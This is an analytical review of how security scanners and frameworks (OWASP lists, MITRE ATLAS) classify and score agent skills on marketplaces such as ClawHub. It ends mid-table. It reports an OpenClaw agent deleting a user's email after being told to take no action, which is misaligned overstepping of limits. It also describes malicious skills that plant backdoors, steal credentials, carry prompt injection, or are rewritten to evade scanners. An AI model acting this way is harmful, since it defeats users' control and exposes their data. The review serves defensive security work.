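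At first sight, AST01 matches the threat score and AST03 matches the risk score. In one of OWASP's examples for AST03, Summer Yue of Meta AI asked an OpenClaw agent to review an email inbox without taking any action, but the agent deleted large amounts of email before someone stopped it. This example suits the risk score well because nobody meant any harm and narrower access would have prevented the loss.

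Other examples for AST03 look hostile, though. They include a "weather assistant" that reads all of the user's API keys, and a skill that plants a lasting backdoor in the file that defines the agent's identity. OWASP also lists the identity-file backdoor under AST01, and it cites a fake package called yutube-dl-core, which a YouTube-summary skill pulls in, as evidence for both AST02 and AST05. Two careful reviewers could therefore follow OWASP's text and still give the same skill different codes.

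Several categories describe something other than the skill itself. Poor Scanning and No Governance, for example, are failures by the people who check or use a skill. A scanner that examines one folder of files will seldom have evidence of either.

AST05 also has two meanings. In the whitepaper and on the project's OWASP summary page, it stands for Unsafe Deserialization, which means loading data files in a way that can trigger hidden code. *Skill / agent instruction surface*, a documentation page from the security scanning vendor Xygeni, uses AST05 for Untrusted External Instructions. That category covers skills that tell the agent to fetch and follow outside text, which its owner can change after a review. Pandey and colleagues also use this newer name. They note that OWASP's repository and whitepaper have diverged, and map to one fixed version. Anyone who merges two reports by category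 code alone could count unsafe deserialization and untrusted instructions as the same problem.

OWASP's own cross-references have a similar problem. The whitepaper links each category to entries in older OWASP lists, but it numbers Excessive Agency, a risk from the list for language-model applications, as LLM09 under Over-Privileged Skills and LLM08 under Weak Isolation.

### MITRE ATLAS and findings without an adversary

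ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under tactics, which are the aims of each stage of an attack. Two of the tactics are specific to AI, according to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary page from the security training site CyberDefenders. AI Model Access covers how an attacker reaches a model, from querying a public service to holding a full copy, and AI Attack Staging covers preparations such as building a backdoor.

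The latest version of ATLAS that Gao and colleagues cite is 2026.07, which MITRE released on 31 July 2026. In August, the training company EC-Council reported that ATLAS had 16 tactics, 170 techniques, 57 case studies and 35 mitigations. The 170 almost certainly includes sub-techniques, since CyberDefenders counts about 101 techniques in version 2026.05, or about 170 with sub-techniques. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques for September 2025, so the combined total has grown by about half in under a year.

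That September version also introduced a grade for the evidence behind each technique. For example, "feasible" means the technique has worked in a research setting. The grade applies to the technique in general, not to a particular finding. A line of code can be harmless even if a scanner tags it with a technique that attackers use every day.

A finding with no adversary fits ATLAS poorly. Suppose a scanner reports that the legitimate backup tool's credential can delete everything in a cloud account. OWASP covers this under AST03. In ATLAS, the scanner can only map it to a technique that a future attacker might use, such as destroying data through the agent's tools. This may help defenders plan for attacks, but it replaces a fact about the tool with a guess about what someone might do. A faulty deletion rule that empties the account involves no attacker, even a hypothetical one, so it has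 no natural place in ATLAS.

A single hostile finding can match several ATLAS entries. *SoK* (2026), a study that classifies prompt-injection attacks, shows that related entries describe different aspects of an attack. The entries for direct and indirect prompt injection describe how hostile text reaches the model. Others, such as data leakage and exfiltration through an agent's tools, describe what the attacker wants, and still others describe a stage of the attack, such as finding out how the system is set up. A poisoned email that makes an assistant send out private files would match at least one entry for its route and another for its goal, although it is only one attack.

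### One access token, four reports

Gao and colleagues give an example of how differently scanners can describe the same skill. The voice-message skill tells the agent to generate audio and then run a script that contacts Feishu/Lark, an office messaging service. The command passes an access token to the script as an argument. This shortcut is common but careless, because other programs on the same machine can often see a command's arguments, and the token may end up in logs.

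| Scanner | Finding | Severity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Agent Scan | Unsafe handling of a credential | High | Block |
| SkillSpector | Missing warnings to the user | Medium | Pass |
| Socket | None about the credential | – | Pass |
| Agent Trust Hub | None about the credential | – | Pass |

The marketplace skills.sh publishes the reports from Snyk, Socket and Agent Trust Hub, so its users would see one block and two passes. They couldn't tell from the passes whether those scanners rated the token harmless or failed to detect it. Users of ClawHub, which publishes SkillSpector's report, would see a warning about something else. Someone counting alerts would find two problems, though both reports concern related parts of the same operation.

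Nothing in the example suggests that the author means harm, so Snyk's finding belongs in the risk score. How much it should raise the score depends on what the token permits and who else can use the machine. Choosing a category is harder, because none of the frameworks has an entry for an honest author who handles a secret carelessly.

| Framework | Closest entry | Why it fits poorly |
|---|---|---|
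| Agentic Top 10 | ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse | Nobody has abused the token |
| Agentic Skills Top 10 | AST03, Over-Privileged Skills | The skill may need exactly the access that the token gives |
| MITRE ATLAS | Unsecured credentials | It describes an attacker who finds the token, not an author who exposes it |

AST03 is still a defensible choice, because OWASP's evidence for that category includes more than 280 skills that exposed API keys and personal data. SkillSpector's finding might instead go under AST04, since it concerns the information the skill gives its users. One careless command could therefore put the same skill under "identity abuse" in one report, "excessive access" in another and "bad metadata" in a third.

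### Threat and risk findings by category

Pandey and colleagues sorted 4,246 findings, 383 about threat and 3,863 about risk. All of them came from reading the skills' files. Each finding has at most one OWASP code, from either the skills list or the general agentic list. The totals and the "at most" figures in the table are calculated from the published numbers.

| Category | Threat findings | Risk findings |
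|---|---|---|
| **Agentic Skills Top 10, total** | **280** | **2,228** |
| Malicious skills | 240 | At most 56 |
| Supply-chain compromise | 12 | 799 |
| Poor scanning | 11 | At most 56 |
| Insecure metadata | 9 | At most 56 |
| Untrusted external instructions | 7 | 202 |
| Over-privileged skills | At most 1 | 1,051 |
| Weak isolation | At most 1 | 120 |
| **Agentic Top 10, total** | **At most 103** | **At most 1,635** |
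| Identity and credential abuse | 38 | 212 |
| Goal and instruction hijack | 27 | 752 |
| Tool misuse | 23 | 376 |

On the skills list, threat and risk findings fall mostly into different categories. Malicious skills account for 240 of the 280 threat findings, while over-privileged skills and supply-chain compromise together account for 83 percent of the risk findings. This gives some support for keeping the scores separate, but not much, because the scanner assigns both the axis (threat or risk) and the category code. A finding it classifies as hostile will therefore tend to go into the category named after malice.

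Some of the 240 findings may also be in the wrong category. OWASP describes malicious skills as ones that appear legitimate but hide something harmful. A kit openly advertised as a hacking tool doesn't match that description, and Pandey and colleagues don't report how many of the findings concern such kits.

The names on the general list are more misleading. "Goal and instruction hijack" sounds like an attack, but 752 of its 779 findings are about risk. They presumably describe skills that somebody could use to redirect the agent, not skills that do so themselves. Of the 811 findings under supply-chain compromise, 799 are about risk, and most of them probably involve no actual compromise. They may instead reflect authors not fixing the versions of the software they depend on, which leaves an opening for a hostile update. Of the 2,871 listings that declare a dependency, 2,830 have at least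 one without a fixed version.

Pandey and colleagues argue that the skills list gathers most threat findings into one category, while the general-purpose schemes spread "the same findings" much more widely. This can't be right for the Agentic Top 10, because no finding has a code from both that list and the skills list. The roughly 100 threat findings coded under the Agentic Top 10 are the ones that were not assigned to the skills list, perhaps because they didn't fit "malicious skills". That category holds 86 percent of the threat findings on the skills list, but 63 percent of all 383 threat findings. A fair comparison would give every finding a code from each list.

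For ATLAS, Pandey and colleagues publish counts by technique only for threat: 215 for external harms, 55 for unsecured credentials, 38 for prompt injection and 37 for supply-chain compromise. These figures can't be compared directly with the OWASP counts, because a finding may have several techniques and is counted once under each. For example, a skill that steals a password and uses it to cause damage could count under both external harms and unsecured credentials. At least 457 findings have no technique, since there are only 3,789 technique mentions for 4,246 findings, and the number is higher if any findings have several.

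The scanner mostly names ATLAS techniques in findings where it has found no attacker. External harms make up about half of the technique mentions for threat, which implies roughly 430 threat mentions in all. The other 3,350 or so, almost nine in ten of all mentions, must then belong to risk findings. Using the number of technique mentions to measure hostile activity would therefore mostly count things an attacker might do one day. The scanner used only 15 different techniques, a small part of the catalogue.

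### Source, mechanism and target

Gao and colleagues try to solve the naming problem by splitting each category into a source, a mechanism and a target. The source is where a malicious influence enters, such as the skill itself or a document the agent reads. The mechanism is how the attack works, such as running code or tampering with a dependency. The target is the harm intended or caused, such as theft of information. They built the scheme from 34 academic papers, 15 industry documents, and the categories that scanners and benchmarks already use. Two of them coded the material independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

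Of 168 threat categories from four scanners, a security standard and a set of detection rules, only 4 left the source unclear and 11 left the mechanism unclear, but 99 (58.9 percent) left the target undetermined. "Supply chain attack", for example, does not indicate whether the attacker wants passwords, money or control of the machine. The missing target matters for both scores because the purpose of an action is often the best evidence of intent, and its result largely determines the damage.

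A risk finding can validly lack a target. An over-broad credential has no target because nobody is pursuing anything, and inventing one would make the finding look like an attack. The scheme is better suited to threats than to risks, because it defines a source as the entry point of something malicious and none of its nine mechanisms covers honest mistakes. The voice-message skill's exposed token would probably have to go under "privilege abuse", which has the same fault as ASI03.

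Scanners can also define similarly named categories differently. Caterpillar's "data exfiltration" category covers sending data out with two common commands, while SkillSpector's also covers collecting secrets and looking through sensitive folders. In a malicious skill called metamask, Cisco's scanner and Caterpillar both flagged the same command, which downloads a script and runs it. Cisco's scanner filed it under "supply chain attack" and Caterpillar under "data exfiltration", although Caterpillar described the finding as remote code execution.

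To measure how much scanners overlap, Gao and colleagues counted mechanisms in four scanners' reports on 386 marketplace skills, using the same method as for the malicious skills. Of the 773 resulting skill-mechanism pairs, 618 (79.9 percent) were each reported by only one scanner.

Much of that figure arises because the scanners report very different amounts. Agent Trust Hub reported 559 of the 773 pairs, while Socket was never the only scanner to report a pair. Even if Agent Trust Hub's 559 pairs had included every pair from the other scanners, it would still have been the only source for 204 of those 559, or 36 percent.

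Comparing Snyk with SkillSpector better shows how much scanners disagree when both find something. For 59 skills, both scanners reported at least one mechanism. They named exactly the same mechanisms for 5 of these skills, some of the same ones for 17, and entirely different ones for 37.

Some of this disagreement is only about names. Gao and colleagues mapped whole categories, not individual findings, so the command in the metamask skill counts as two different mechanisms. The method can also hide real differences, because two scanners may report the same mechanism based on different lines in a skill. The 79.9 percent therefore measures how differently the scanners describe skills, not how many problems each one misses. Someone would have to check the extra findings against the skills to find out which are correct.

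A malicious skill often needs more than one label. Of 317 such skills, 271 (85.5 percent) had at least two mechanisms, and 169 had at least two targets. These figures are less certain because a language model filled in some missing details from the skills' contents, and people had not finished checking its additions. For example, Cisco's scanner put three findings in a skill called botroast under "data exfiltration". One was an instruction to submit data every 24 hours, another extended the collection to any content in the workspace, and a third sent personal files to an outside service. All three have the same purpose, but a reviewer who removed only the 24-hour instruction would leave the other two in place.

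### Written rules for assigning codes

The Agent Incident Registry is a better model for mapping, mainly because outsiders can check how it works. Kumar and colleagues state what evidence each code requires, allow several codes per record and list the dominant one first. For every assignment, they record the reason and whether a person or a rule made it. They also mark 36 records as out of scope instead of forcing them into the nearest category. These are mostly failures of perception or planning in machines that don't use generative AI. Links to ATLAS are optional, and a missing link doesn't count as evidence that no technique applies.

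Pandey and colleagues disclose less about their mapping. The findings come with framework codes, but the rules for assigning them are not public. The researchers grouped findings into the patterns they report, such as sensitive data crossing a trust boundary, by matching keywords in 2,458 different titles. About 5 percent of threat findings and 13 percent of risk findings matched no keyword and went into separate default groups for threat and risk. The researchers checked 74 assignments by hand but don't give the error rate.

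Written rules make a mapping easier to check but don't guarantee that it is correct. In the registry, 175 of the 451 coded records were coded by rules alone. A second person reviewed the earlier labels with those labels visible, which makes agreement more likely. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no agreement rate and advise against using the counts to estimate how common each problem is.

A scanner also can't use the registry's rules as written, because they describe events that have happened or been demonstrated. ASI01 requires an attacker's text to have redirected the agent, and ASI04 requires something hostile, compromised or altered. Under those rules, most of the 752 risk findings about hijacking would probably lose their code, and so would a package whose only fault is an unpinned version. A scanner could keep these codes if it recorded whether it had observed the problem or only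 found that it was possible. It should also record which version of the list it used, because AST05 has two meanings.

Kumar and colleagues state that they use the OWASP codes to search for mechanisms, "not as a severity score". That warning is especially relevant to the skills list, because readers could mistake its severity labels for ratings of individual findings. OWASP labels the whole supply-chain compromise category critical. Pandey and colleagues put 799 risk findings in that category, but only 2 of all their risk findings had a critical rating, so at least 797 of the 799 had a lower one.

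The category is also an unreliable sign of intent. One Xygeni check covers skill and agent instruction files, where a harmful order can look like any other sentence. Xygeni rates the check "info" but gives it the code AST01, Malicious Skills. A dashboard that took its ratings from the codes would show this notice as a critical finding about a malicious skill.

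## Can the two scores be compared or merged into one number?

The threat score measures the strength of the evidence for malicious intent, while the risk score measures the size of a possible loss. A threat score of 0.7 is therefore not equivalent to a risk score of 7.0, even though multiplying it by ten gives the same number. Security teams still merge such scores to decide which listing to look at first, and the resulting order depends heavily on how they merge them.

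### Two scales with no common unit

In the study by Pandey and colleagues, only 3.3 percent of the listings had a threat score of at least 0.70, the threshold for a malicious verdict, but 25.7 percent had a risk score of at least 7.0, the threshold for high exposure. Among listings with any exposure, a risk score of 7.0 was ordinary, slightly below the median.

The totals are no easier to compare. About 49.0 percent of the listings carried risk and 5.4 percent had a threat verdict, but this doesn't mean that risk is nine times as common as malice. Pandey and colleagues point out that the ratio "is not itself a quantity", because each share depends on where somebody set a threshold.

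Both scores are also ordinal, so they show order but not how far apart two cases are. A threat score of 0.9 reflects stronger evidence than 0.6, but the difference may not be as large as that between 0.6 and 0.3. A risk score of 8.0 doesn't mean twice the damage of 4.0. Even zero is unreliable, because at least 1,250 listings in the study had an exposure score of zero despite having a capability that the researchers count as elevated.

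OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores across findings, because the step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in real damage as the step from 9.0 to 10.0. An average of 6.0 could come from two moderate flaws or from one trivial flaw and one catastrophic one. OWASP tells users to go by severity band instead, treating 9.4 and 9.7 as equal but 6.8 and 7.2 as different, because the line between medium and high runs between them. It also cautions that AIVSS scores aren't directly comparable with CVSS base scores, although every AIVSS score starts from one and both use the same bands. Threat and risk scores have much less in common than AIVSS and CVSS scores do, so there is even less reason to compare them directly.

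The advice on bands is only partly convincing. It treats 7.0 as equal to 8.9 but different from 6.9, and OWASP took the boundaries from CVSS for consistency, not because the damage changes at 7.0. For the assistant that gives inaccurate answers, a half-point change in one factor was enough to cross that boundary. The AIVSS formula also treats its inputs in roughly the way OWASP tells users not to treat its results. It adds up ratings of 0, 0.5 and 1, which assumes that two partial ratings are worth one full one.

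### Severity of a finding and severity of a listing

Replacing the numbers with words such as "critical" doesn't solve the problem, because the words also have different meanings. Pandey and colleagues' scanner rated the severity of each finding separately from the exposure level of the listing.

| Severity | Threat findings | Risk findings |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 186 | 2 |
| High | 167 | 1,262 |
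| Medium or lower | 30 | 2,599 |
| Total | 383 | 3,863 |

A dashboard that sorted all findings by severity would put 188 at the top, 186 of them about threat. One that sorted listings by exposure would put 749 critical listings at the top, 561 of them with a benign verdict. People using the two dashboards would get very different ideas of what is wrong with the same skills.

The 2 critical risk findings are consistent with the 749 critical listings because a finding covers one observation, while an exposure level covers the whole skill. Lakera's *Agent Risk Assessment*, the documentation for a commercial product that rates agents, gives the rule "Combinations escalate; scores do not sum." Its example is the lethal trifecta, three elements that can be worse together even if none is alarming alone.

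Averaging the findings would be especially misleading. Each extra minor finding would lower the average, so a skill could appear safer because the scanner found more problems in it.

The high severities on the threat side may also be less informative than they seem. A model that classifies a finding as malicious will probably rate it critical for that reason, so the severity would mostly repeat the judgement of intent. On the risk side, a critical rating has to be based on the potential damage.

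### Three ways to rank three listings

Suppose a reviewer has time to review only one of three listings. Listing A clearly deceives its users but has little access, with a threat score of 0.9 and a risk score of 4.0. Listing B is an apparently honest tool that controls a company's cloud systems, with a threat score of 0.2 and a risk score of 9.5. Listing C has moderate access and an undocumented upload that might be innocent, with a threat score of 0.6 and a risk score of 6.5. The table shows the results of dividing the risk scores by ten and then combining the two scores in three common ways.

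| Listing | Threat | Risk, 0 to 1 | Product | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.36 | **1.30** | 0.90 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 1.15 | **0.95** |
| C | 0.6 | 0.65 | **0.39** | 1.25 | 0.65 |

Each method ranks a different listing first. C has the highest product because neither of its scores is low. A has the highest sum because its strong evidence of malice makes up for its limited reach. The maximum uses only the higher of each listing's two scores, and B's is slightly above the others'.

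A reviewer who adds the two scores still has to decide how much each one counts. With equal weights, A comes first. If risk counts 1.25 times as much as threat, C comes first, and at 1.5 times, B does. A fairly small change in the relative weight, which nobody can measure, can therefore put any of the three first.

The product has a different weakness, which is that relabeling the threat scale can change the ranking. Since the scale is ordinal, squaring every threat score should make no difference, because 0.81, 0.36 and 0.04 put the listings in the same order as 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. But the products become 0.32 for A, 0.23 for C and 0.04 for B, so A overtakes C even though the skills haven't changed.

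Multiplying the two scores would make some sense if the threat score were a real probability of malice and the risk score a real loss, because the product would then be the expected loss from malicious authors. It would still leave out losses from honest mistakes and from outsiders who hijack a benign tool. A backup tool with a threat score of zero would get a product of zero, however much data it could delete. Ranking by the product would therefore put most of the 1,306 benign listings with high or critical exposure at the bottom of the queue.

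The choice of method matters only when one listing is worse on threat and the other is worse on risk. A fourth listing with a threat score of 0.95 and a risk score of 9.6 would come first under all three methods, because it is worse than the others on both scores.

### One marketplace's weights

Scout's *We Rewrote the Security Scoring. Here's Why* describes how a small site called the Skills Marketplace changed its scoring in February 2026. The site had audited about 600 skills and labeled each one separately for malicious intent and danger. The danger label soon proved almost useless. Several skills were labeled "high danger" because they used the shell, which most legitimate skills do, and the site worried that its whole catalogue would look dangerous.

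It replaced the labels with three scores from 0 to 100, then merged the scores into one number called Overall Exposure. The weights determine the values in the last column.

| Score | What it measures | Weight | Most it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent | Evidence that the author meant harm | 1.0 | 100 |
| Inherent capability | Damage the skill could do if it went wrong | 0.01 | 1 |
| Misuse surface | How likely an agent is to go wrong with the skill | 0.05 | 5 |

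A skill with no malicious findings can therefore never score above 6. In Scout's own example, an honest, powerful file manager that acts without asking for confirmation scores about 4.6. A skill that steals credentials scores about 80. Most people would take a score of 4.6 out of 100 as little cause for worry, although Scout also advises users to understand what such a tool can do before they give it to an autonomous agent.

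The weights also make improvements hard to see. If the backup tool's developer replaced its credential with a much narrower one and its capability score fell from 100 to 20, its Overall Exposure would drop by only 0.8. Despite its name, Overall Exposure is mostly a threat score with a small adjustment for capability.

Scout's reason for the weights is that even a little detected malice should dominate the result. That priority is defensible, but it doesn't explain why the weights are 0.01 and 0.05 rather than, say, 0.03 and 0.03. The site could get nearly the same order without weights by sorting on malicious intent first and breaking ties with the other scores.

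Because the weights are so lopsided, the result depends heavily on how auditors judge intent. The site's auditors class each finding as malicious, negligent (such as writing API keys to a file that anyone can read) or accidental (such as a delete tool with no confirmation step). This distinction is useful, and it includes a category for carelessness, which the threat and risk scores lack. But only malicious findings count towards the first score. If a thief made the theft look like sloppy code and the auditor called it negligent, the skill would fall from about 80 to no more than 6. Reviewers often disagree about intent, so this could easily happen.

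The site does plan to let users filter by the separate scores, which would help those who know to look. (Its threat codes, AST-01 to AST-10, are its own and don't match OWASP's.)

Expert judgments can provide better support for a merged number. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, tested the formula of CVSS version 3.1, which critics had called unintuitive and poorly justified. Twelve members of the group that maintains CVSS compared 66 types of vulnerability, covering 90 percent of those in the US National Vulnerability Database, and judged which were more severe. A voting procedure combined their answers. The researchers then found the scores closest to the official ones that fully agreed with the combined answers. The official scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most.

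This is good evidence that the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions, but not that those opinions match real losses or that other people will rate the inputs consistently. A marketplace could run a similar test by showing experienced reviewers many pairs like A and B, asking which they would open first, and fitting the weights to their answers. The reviewers might not agree, because the CVSS experts had a shared idea of severity, while a choice between A and B also depends on what the user has to lose.

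### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts debated a similar merger long before anyone scored skills. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. These quantities have units, so multiplying them is more reasonable than multiplying a threat score by a risk score. Cox still found serious faults in the formula. The numbers are subjective and ambiguous, the results for separate risks don't sum correctly, and a ranking by risk doesn't show a defender how best to spend a budget. Two of the criticisms, about dependence and adaptation, apply especially well to skills.

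First, the terms depend on each other. Suppose listing X contains a scrambled script that is equally likely to be a password stealer, with a possible loss of 10, or a harmless library, with a loss of 0. Listing Y can certainly cause a loss of 6, and its author is equally likely to intend that loss or not.

| Listing | Average chance of malice | Average possible loss | Product of the averages | Expected loss from malice |
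|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Y | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |

The product ranks Y first, but X is more dangerous because it is malicious in exactly the case where it can do the most damage. The averages don't show this. Skills probably often resemble X, since a hidden theft is both evidence of malice and a source of damage.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) largely agreed with Cox. The committee accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break down risk. But it rejected multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk, because they aren't independent and a change in one can affect the others. It had no such objection for floods and earthquakes, which don't adapt to defenses as terrorists can, and it judged the department's models of these hazards close to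 the state of the art.

An attacker might use a risk ranking to choose an attack. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. If an attacker sees the ranking and avoids the top two because the defenders will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they will probably fail, the third becomes the most likely attack, which makes the ranking wrong. If another attacker trusts the experts and picks the attack they rate most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

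Keeping the ranking secret doesn't fully solve this. In another of their examples, an attack has a 30 percent chance of success at one target and a 60 percent chance at a second. A successful attack would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target, reducing the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both, reducing the deaths at each to 200,000. Based on these probabilities, the defender would protect only the second target, saving 540,000 lives on average. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the second attack will work, the attacker will turn to the first target the 40 percent of the time that it won't. Protecting both then saves more lives, 576,000 on average. The defender's probabilities were correct but didn't account for what the attacker would know when choosing.

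An attacker can do similar research with little effort by running public scanners on a draft of a malicious skill and rewriting whatever they flag. A published formula makes this easier because it shows which score to work on. Under the Skills Marketplace's weights, hiding the intent is worth up to 100 points and reducing the access is worth at most 1, so the attacker has almost no reason to limit what the skill can access.

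The comparison is limited because a terrorism analyst has to predict an attack that nobody has started, while a scanner examines a skill that already exists. Many malicious authors also don't seem to adapt very carefully. For example, the actor who published 85 skills reused 26 identical lines in them. So a threat score can still be useful against attackers who put in little effort, but it will be least reliable against those who study it.

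Ezell, who had co-written a paper in favour of the formula, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't consider what they themselves don't know, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a counterexample doesn't show how often a formula goes wrong in practice, and a rough guide that is usually right could still be useful. Their better point is that nobody had shown that the formula did better than chance. Nobody has shown that the marketplace's weights do better than chance either.

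Government analysts had trouble with weights too. For most of its risk-based grants, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave threat a weight of 20 percent and consequence 80 percent, and for some programmes 10 and 90. The National Research Council found that FEMA had chosen these weights ad hoc, without outside technical review, and that the result was close to a ranking by population. FEMA made consequence count at least four times as much as threat, while the Skills Marketplace makes malice count a hundred times as much as capability. FEMA wanted its grants to depend less on guesses about terrorists, and the marketplace wanted to stop frightening users about the shell. But in each case the merged number was close to one of its inputs, and the agency or the site could have published that input separately, labelled as what it was.

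The committee also described a pandemic flu study in which modellers gave separate estimates of how many people would fall ill, die and miss work under seven scenarios, and left officials to judge the overall risk. That is feasible for seven scenarios and a few officials with time to read, but much less feasible for 6,309 listings.

### Why people still want one number

A team needs an order in which to open reports. With two separate lists, whoever is on duty has to choose between A and B, and may choose differently from one day to the next. A written formula at least gives the same order every time, and other people can criticise it. Bands alone aren't enough either. If a team follows OWASP's advice and treats all critical scores as equal, the 749 listings with critical exposure are all tied.

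Pandey and colleagues doubt that repeated warnings at installation would be a sufficient control, because people get used to security warnings. Users who see a threat score, a risk score and eleven capabilities for every skill may likewise soon stop reading any of them.

Lakera combines intent and potential damage by a rule instead of arithmetic. It gives each agent one rating, from low to critical, so that a security team can compare many agents at once. A finding is critical if an attacker's path to a loss is complete or if somebody has confirmed hostile intent. Either condition is enough, so a low risk on one can't offset a high risk on the other. A panel then lists the risks that led to the rating. Under this rule, A would be critical once somebody had confirmed the deception, and B would be critical only if an outsider had a complete path to misuse it.

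The rule still contains a value judgement, because somebody decided that confirmed malice and a complete path belong in the same band. But it doesn't require anyone to say how many points of risk equal a tenth of a point of threat. The judgement is also easier to find and dispute than one expressed as a weight of 0.05. OWASP is working on something similar, decision trees that would turn AIVSS bands into decisions suited to a particular organisation.

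A formula is easier to defend if it is used only to order the review queue. A skill's place in the queue doesn't show how malicious it is or how much damage it could do, but readers could easily assume that a score like "62 out of 100" measures both. A marketplace could use whichever formula its reviewers find most helpful, change it when they disagree with the order, and show users the two original scores.

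## What should a reviewer do with each combination of scores?

A reviewer can use the threat score to decide whether to keep a skill, and the risk score to decide how tightly to limit it. No single source covers every combination of high and low scores, so the actions below draw on several. The counts come from the sample of Pandey and colleagues, who treat any suspicious or malicious verdict as high threat and an exposure score of 7 or more as high risk.

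| Threat | Risk | Listings | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 4,665 | Install, and check again after updates |
| Low | High | 1,306 | Limit the skill's access before using it |
| High | Low | 23 | Hold the skill and check the evidence |
| High | High | 315 | Block the skill at once, then check the evidence |

### The four combinations

**Low threat, low risk.** *Security Audits*, the ClawHub marketplace's user guide, defines "Pass" as having no visible issue above low risk, but still advises users to check the skill's owner, its version and the credentials it asks for. A reviewer should next check whether anything could change after installation. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 75 listings relied on a dependency at an address that a stranger might be able to take over. Low scores won't protect the user if the scanner has missed something, because the skill still runs with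 all of the agent's access. But it makes more sense to read a random sample, because reading all 4,665 listings for ten minutes each would take almost 800 hours, and holding them back would delay thousands of harmless skills.

When a skill scores **low on threat and high on risk**, the user should narrow the credential's permissions, run the skill away from important files, or require approval for actions that can't be undone. To choose among these, the reviewer needs to know what the credential permits and whether the skill reads text from strangers. With too few limits, a bug or a planted instruction could empty an account. Overly tight limits also do harm, for instance if they stop a backup tool from writing to its folder and the user doesn't notice until the files are gone.

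A reviewer who finds a flaw in such a skill should usually report it to the author rather than the marketplace. According to ClawHub's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the marketplace accepts reports about unsafe content such as malicious listings, misleading metadata and undeclared credentials. An honest skill that discloses its access has none of these problems. OpenClaw also states that ClawHub doesn't patch other people's skills.

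**High threat, low risk.** All 23 of these listings were suspicious, not malicious, and had medium exposure. Little can go wrong quickly, so the reviewer has time to read the lines that caused the verdict, compare them with the description and ask the author about them before making an accusation. If the author did mean to deceive users, the skill should be removed even if it takes only trivial data.

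ClawHub would probably not show this combination. Its risk level is supposed to describe how much power a skill has, but "malicious signals" are enough for a rating of High, so the font-stealing skill would get a high risk level. That does users no harm, since they shouldn't install the skill anyway, but anyone who used ClawHub's levels to study whether malicious skills are powerful would find a correlation created by ClawHub's own rating rule.

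**High threat, high risk.** The reviewer should block the skill before investigating, because a password stealer can finish in seconds. If the skill has already run, the user should delete it and replace every password and key that the agent could reach. The reviewer should then check where the skill sent data and what else its publisher has uploaded.

A mistaken ban can do a developer serious harm. According to Tessl's *clawhub moderation*, a copy of the instructions for ClawHub's moderators, banning a user revokes their access tokens and hides all of their skills. Lifting the ban restores the skills but not the tokens. It is therefore safer to block one version based on a score and to ban its publisher only after a person has confirmed the evidence. OpenClaw similarly uses automated signals to decide what needs review, not as proof of abuse, though it may skip the warning when abuse is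 obvious.

### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

In the process Koc and colleagues describe, a publisher uploads a skill or links to its source, and the scanners examine it. A language model then receives their results, along with the skill's origin, metadata and any moderation history. The model labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious, and ClawHub publishes this verdict with a summary called a Skill Card. The model also outputs a confidence level, which was high for 87.1 percent of the skills in the paper's data. A further step, in which ClawHub would sign approved skills, was still a proposal.

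The model mainly checks whether the skill's name, description, requested access and contents fit together. According to ClawHub's guide, "powerful behavior is not automatically bad". A skill that reads a mailbox can therefore be rated clean if its purpose is to sort email, but suspicious if its purpose is to convert currencies.

Users see the result as a status and a risk level. The status is Pass, Review, Warn or Malicious, or it shows that the audit is unfinished or has failed. A suspicious verdict presumably appears as Review or Warn. A malicious verdict means that users should not install the skill, and a suspicious one means that they should read the findings and decide for themselves.

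That can be a lot to ask. In February 2026, ClawHub's *ClawScan security* (2026) rated a security tool called SecureClaw suspicious with high confidence, although the tool seemed to do what it claimed. It changed the agent's configuration automatically, some changes remained after removal, and it fetched security notices from a remote server. A user would have to decide whether those changes are acceptable, and the sensible way to do that is to try the tool on a machine with nothing valuable on it. Few people will do this for every skill rated suspicious when more than a third of the marketplace has that rating.

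ClawHub's capability labels are separate from its verdicts, and they can be wrong too. The skill *openclaw-doc*, by amazcuter, is mostly a user guide. Its page carried a warning of "suspicious patterns", and its labels included "Requires wallet" and "Can make purchases", but ClawHub's review rated it benign with high confidence. The skill probably got those labels because it explains payments, not because it can make them.

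### Checks at another marketplace

Pandey and colleagues report that, according to its documentation, the marketplace skillsmp scans skills automatically when a user installs them. They found no mention in ClawHub's documentation of a mandatory review before publication. However, Koc and colleagues, some of whom work for the foundation behind ClawHub, describe a check before a skill enters the catalogue. The two accounts may differ because the check doesn't always finish in time, since OpenClaw lists "pending" among the outcomes that public pages may show.

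A scan at installation can apply the latest detection rules to the exact version the user will get, but it protects only people who install through the marketplace. A check before publication also protects people who copy the folder by hand. Neither would catch a hostile change to a package that the skill downloads later. Pandey and colleagues didn't test either marketplace's checks, so the difference in timing is no reason to trust one more than the other.

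### Why authors' declarations are not enough

A reviewer with 1,306 honest but powerful skills to manage can't rely on what each skill's author declares. The only field close to such a declaration is the optional list of tools in SKILL.md, which removes confirmation prompts without restricting access. Pandey and colleagues could read the metadata of 6,061 listings, and only 770 of them listed any tools. The researchers compared those lists with what each skill's contents could do.

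| Accuracy of the list | Listings | Share of the 770 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the contents | 166 | 22% |
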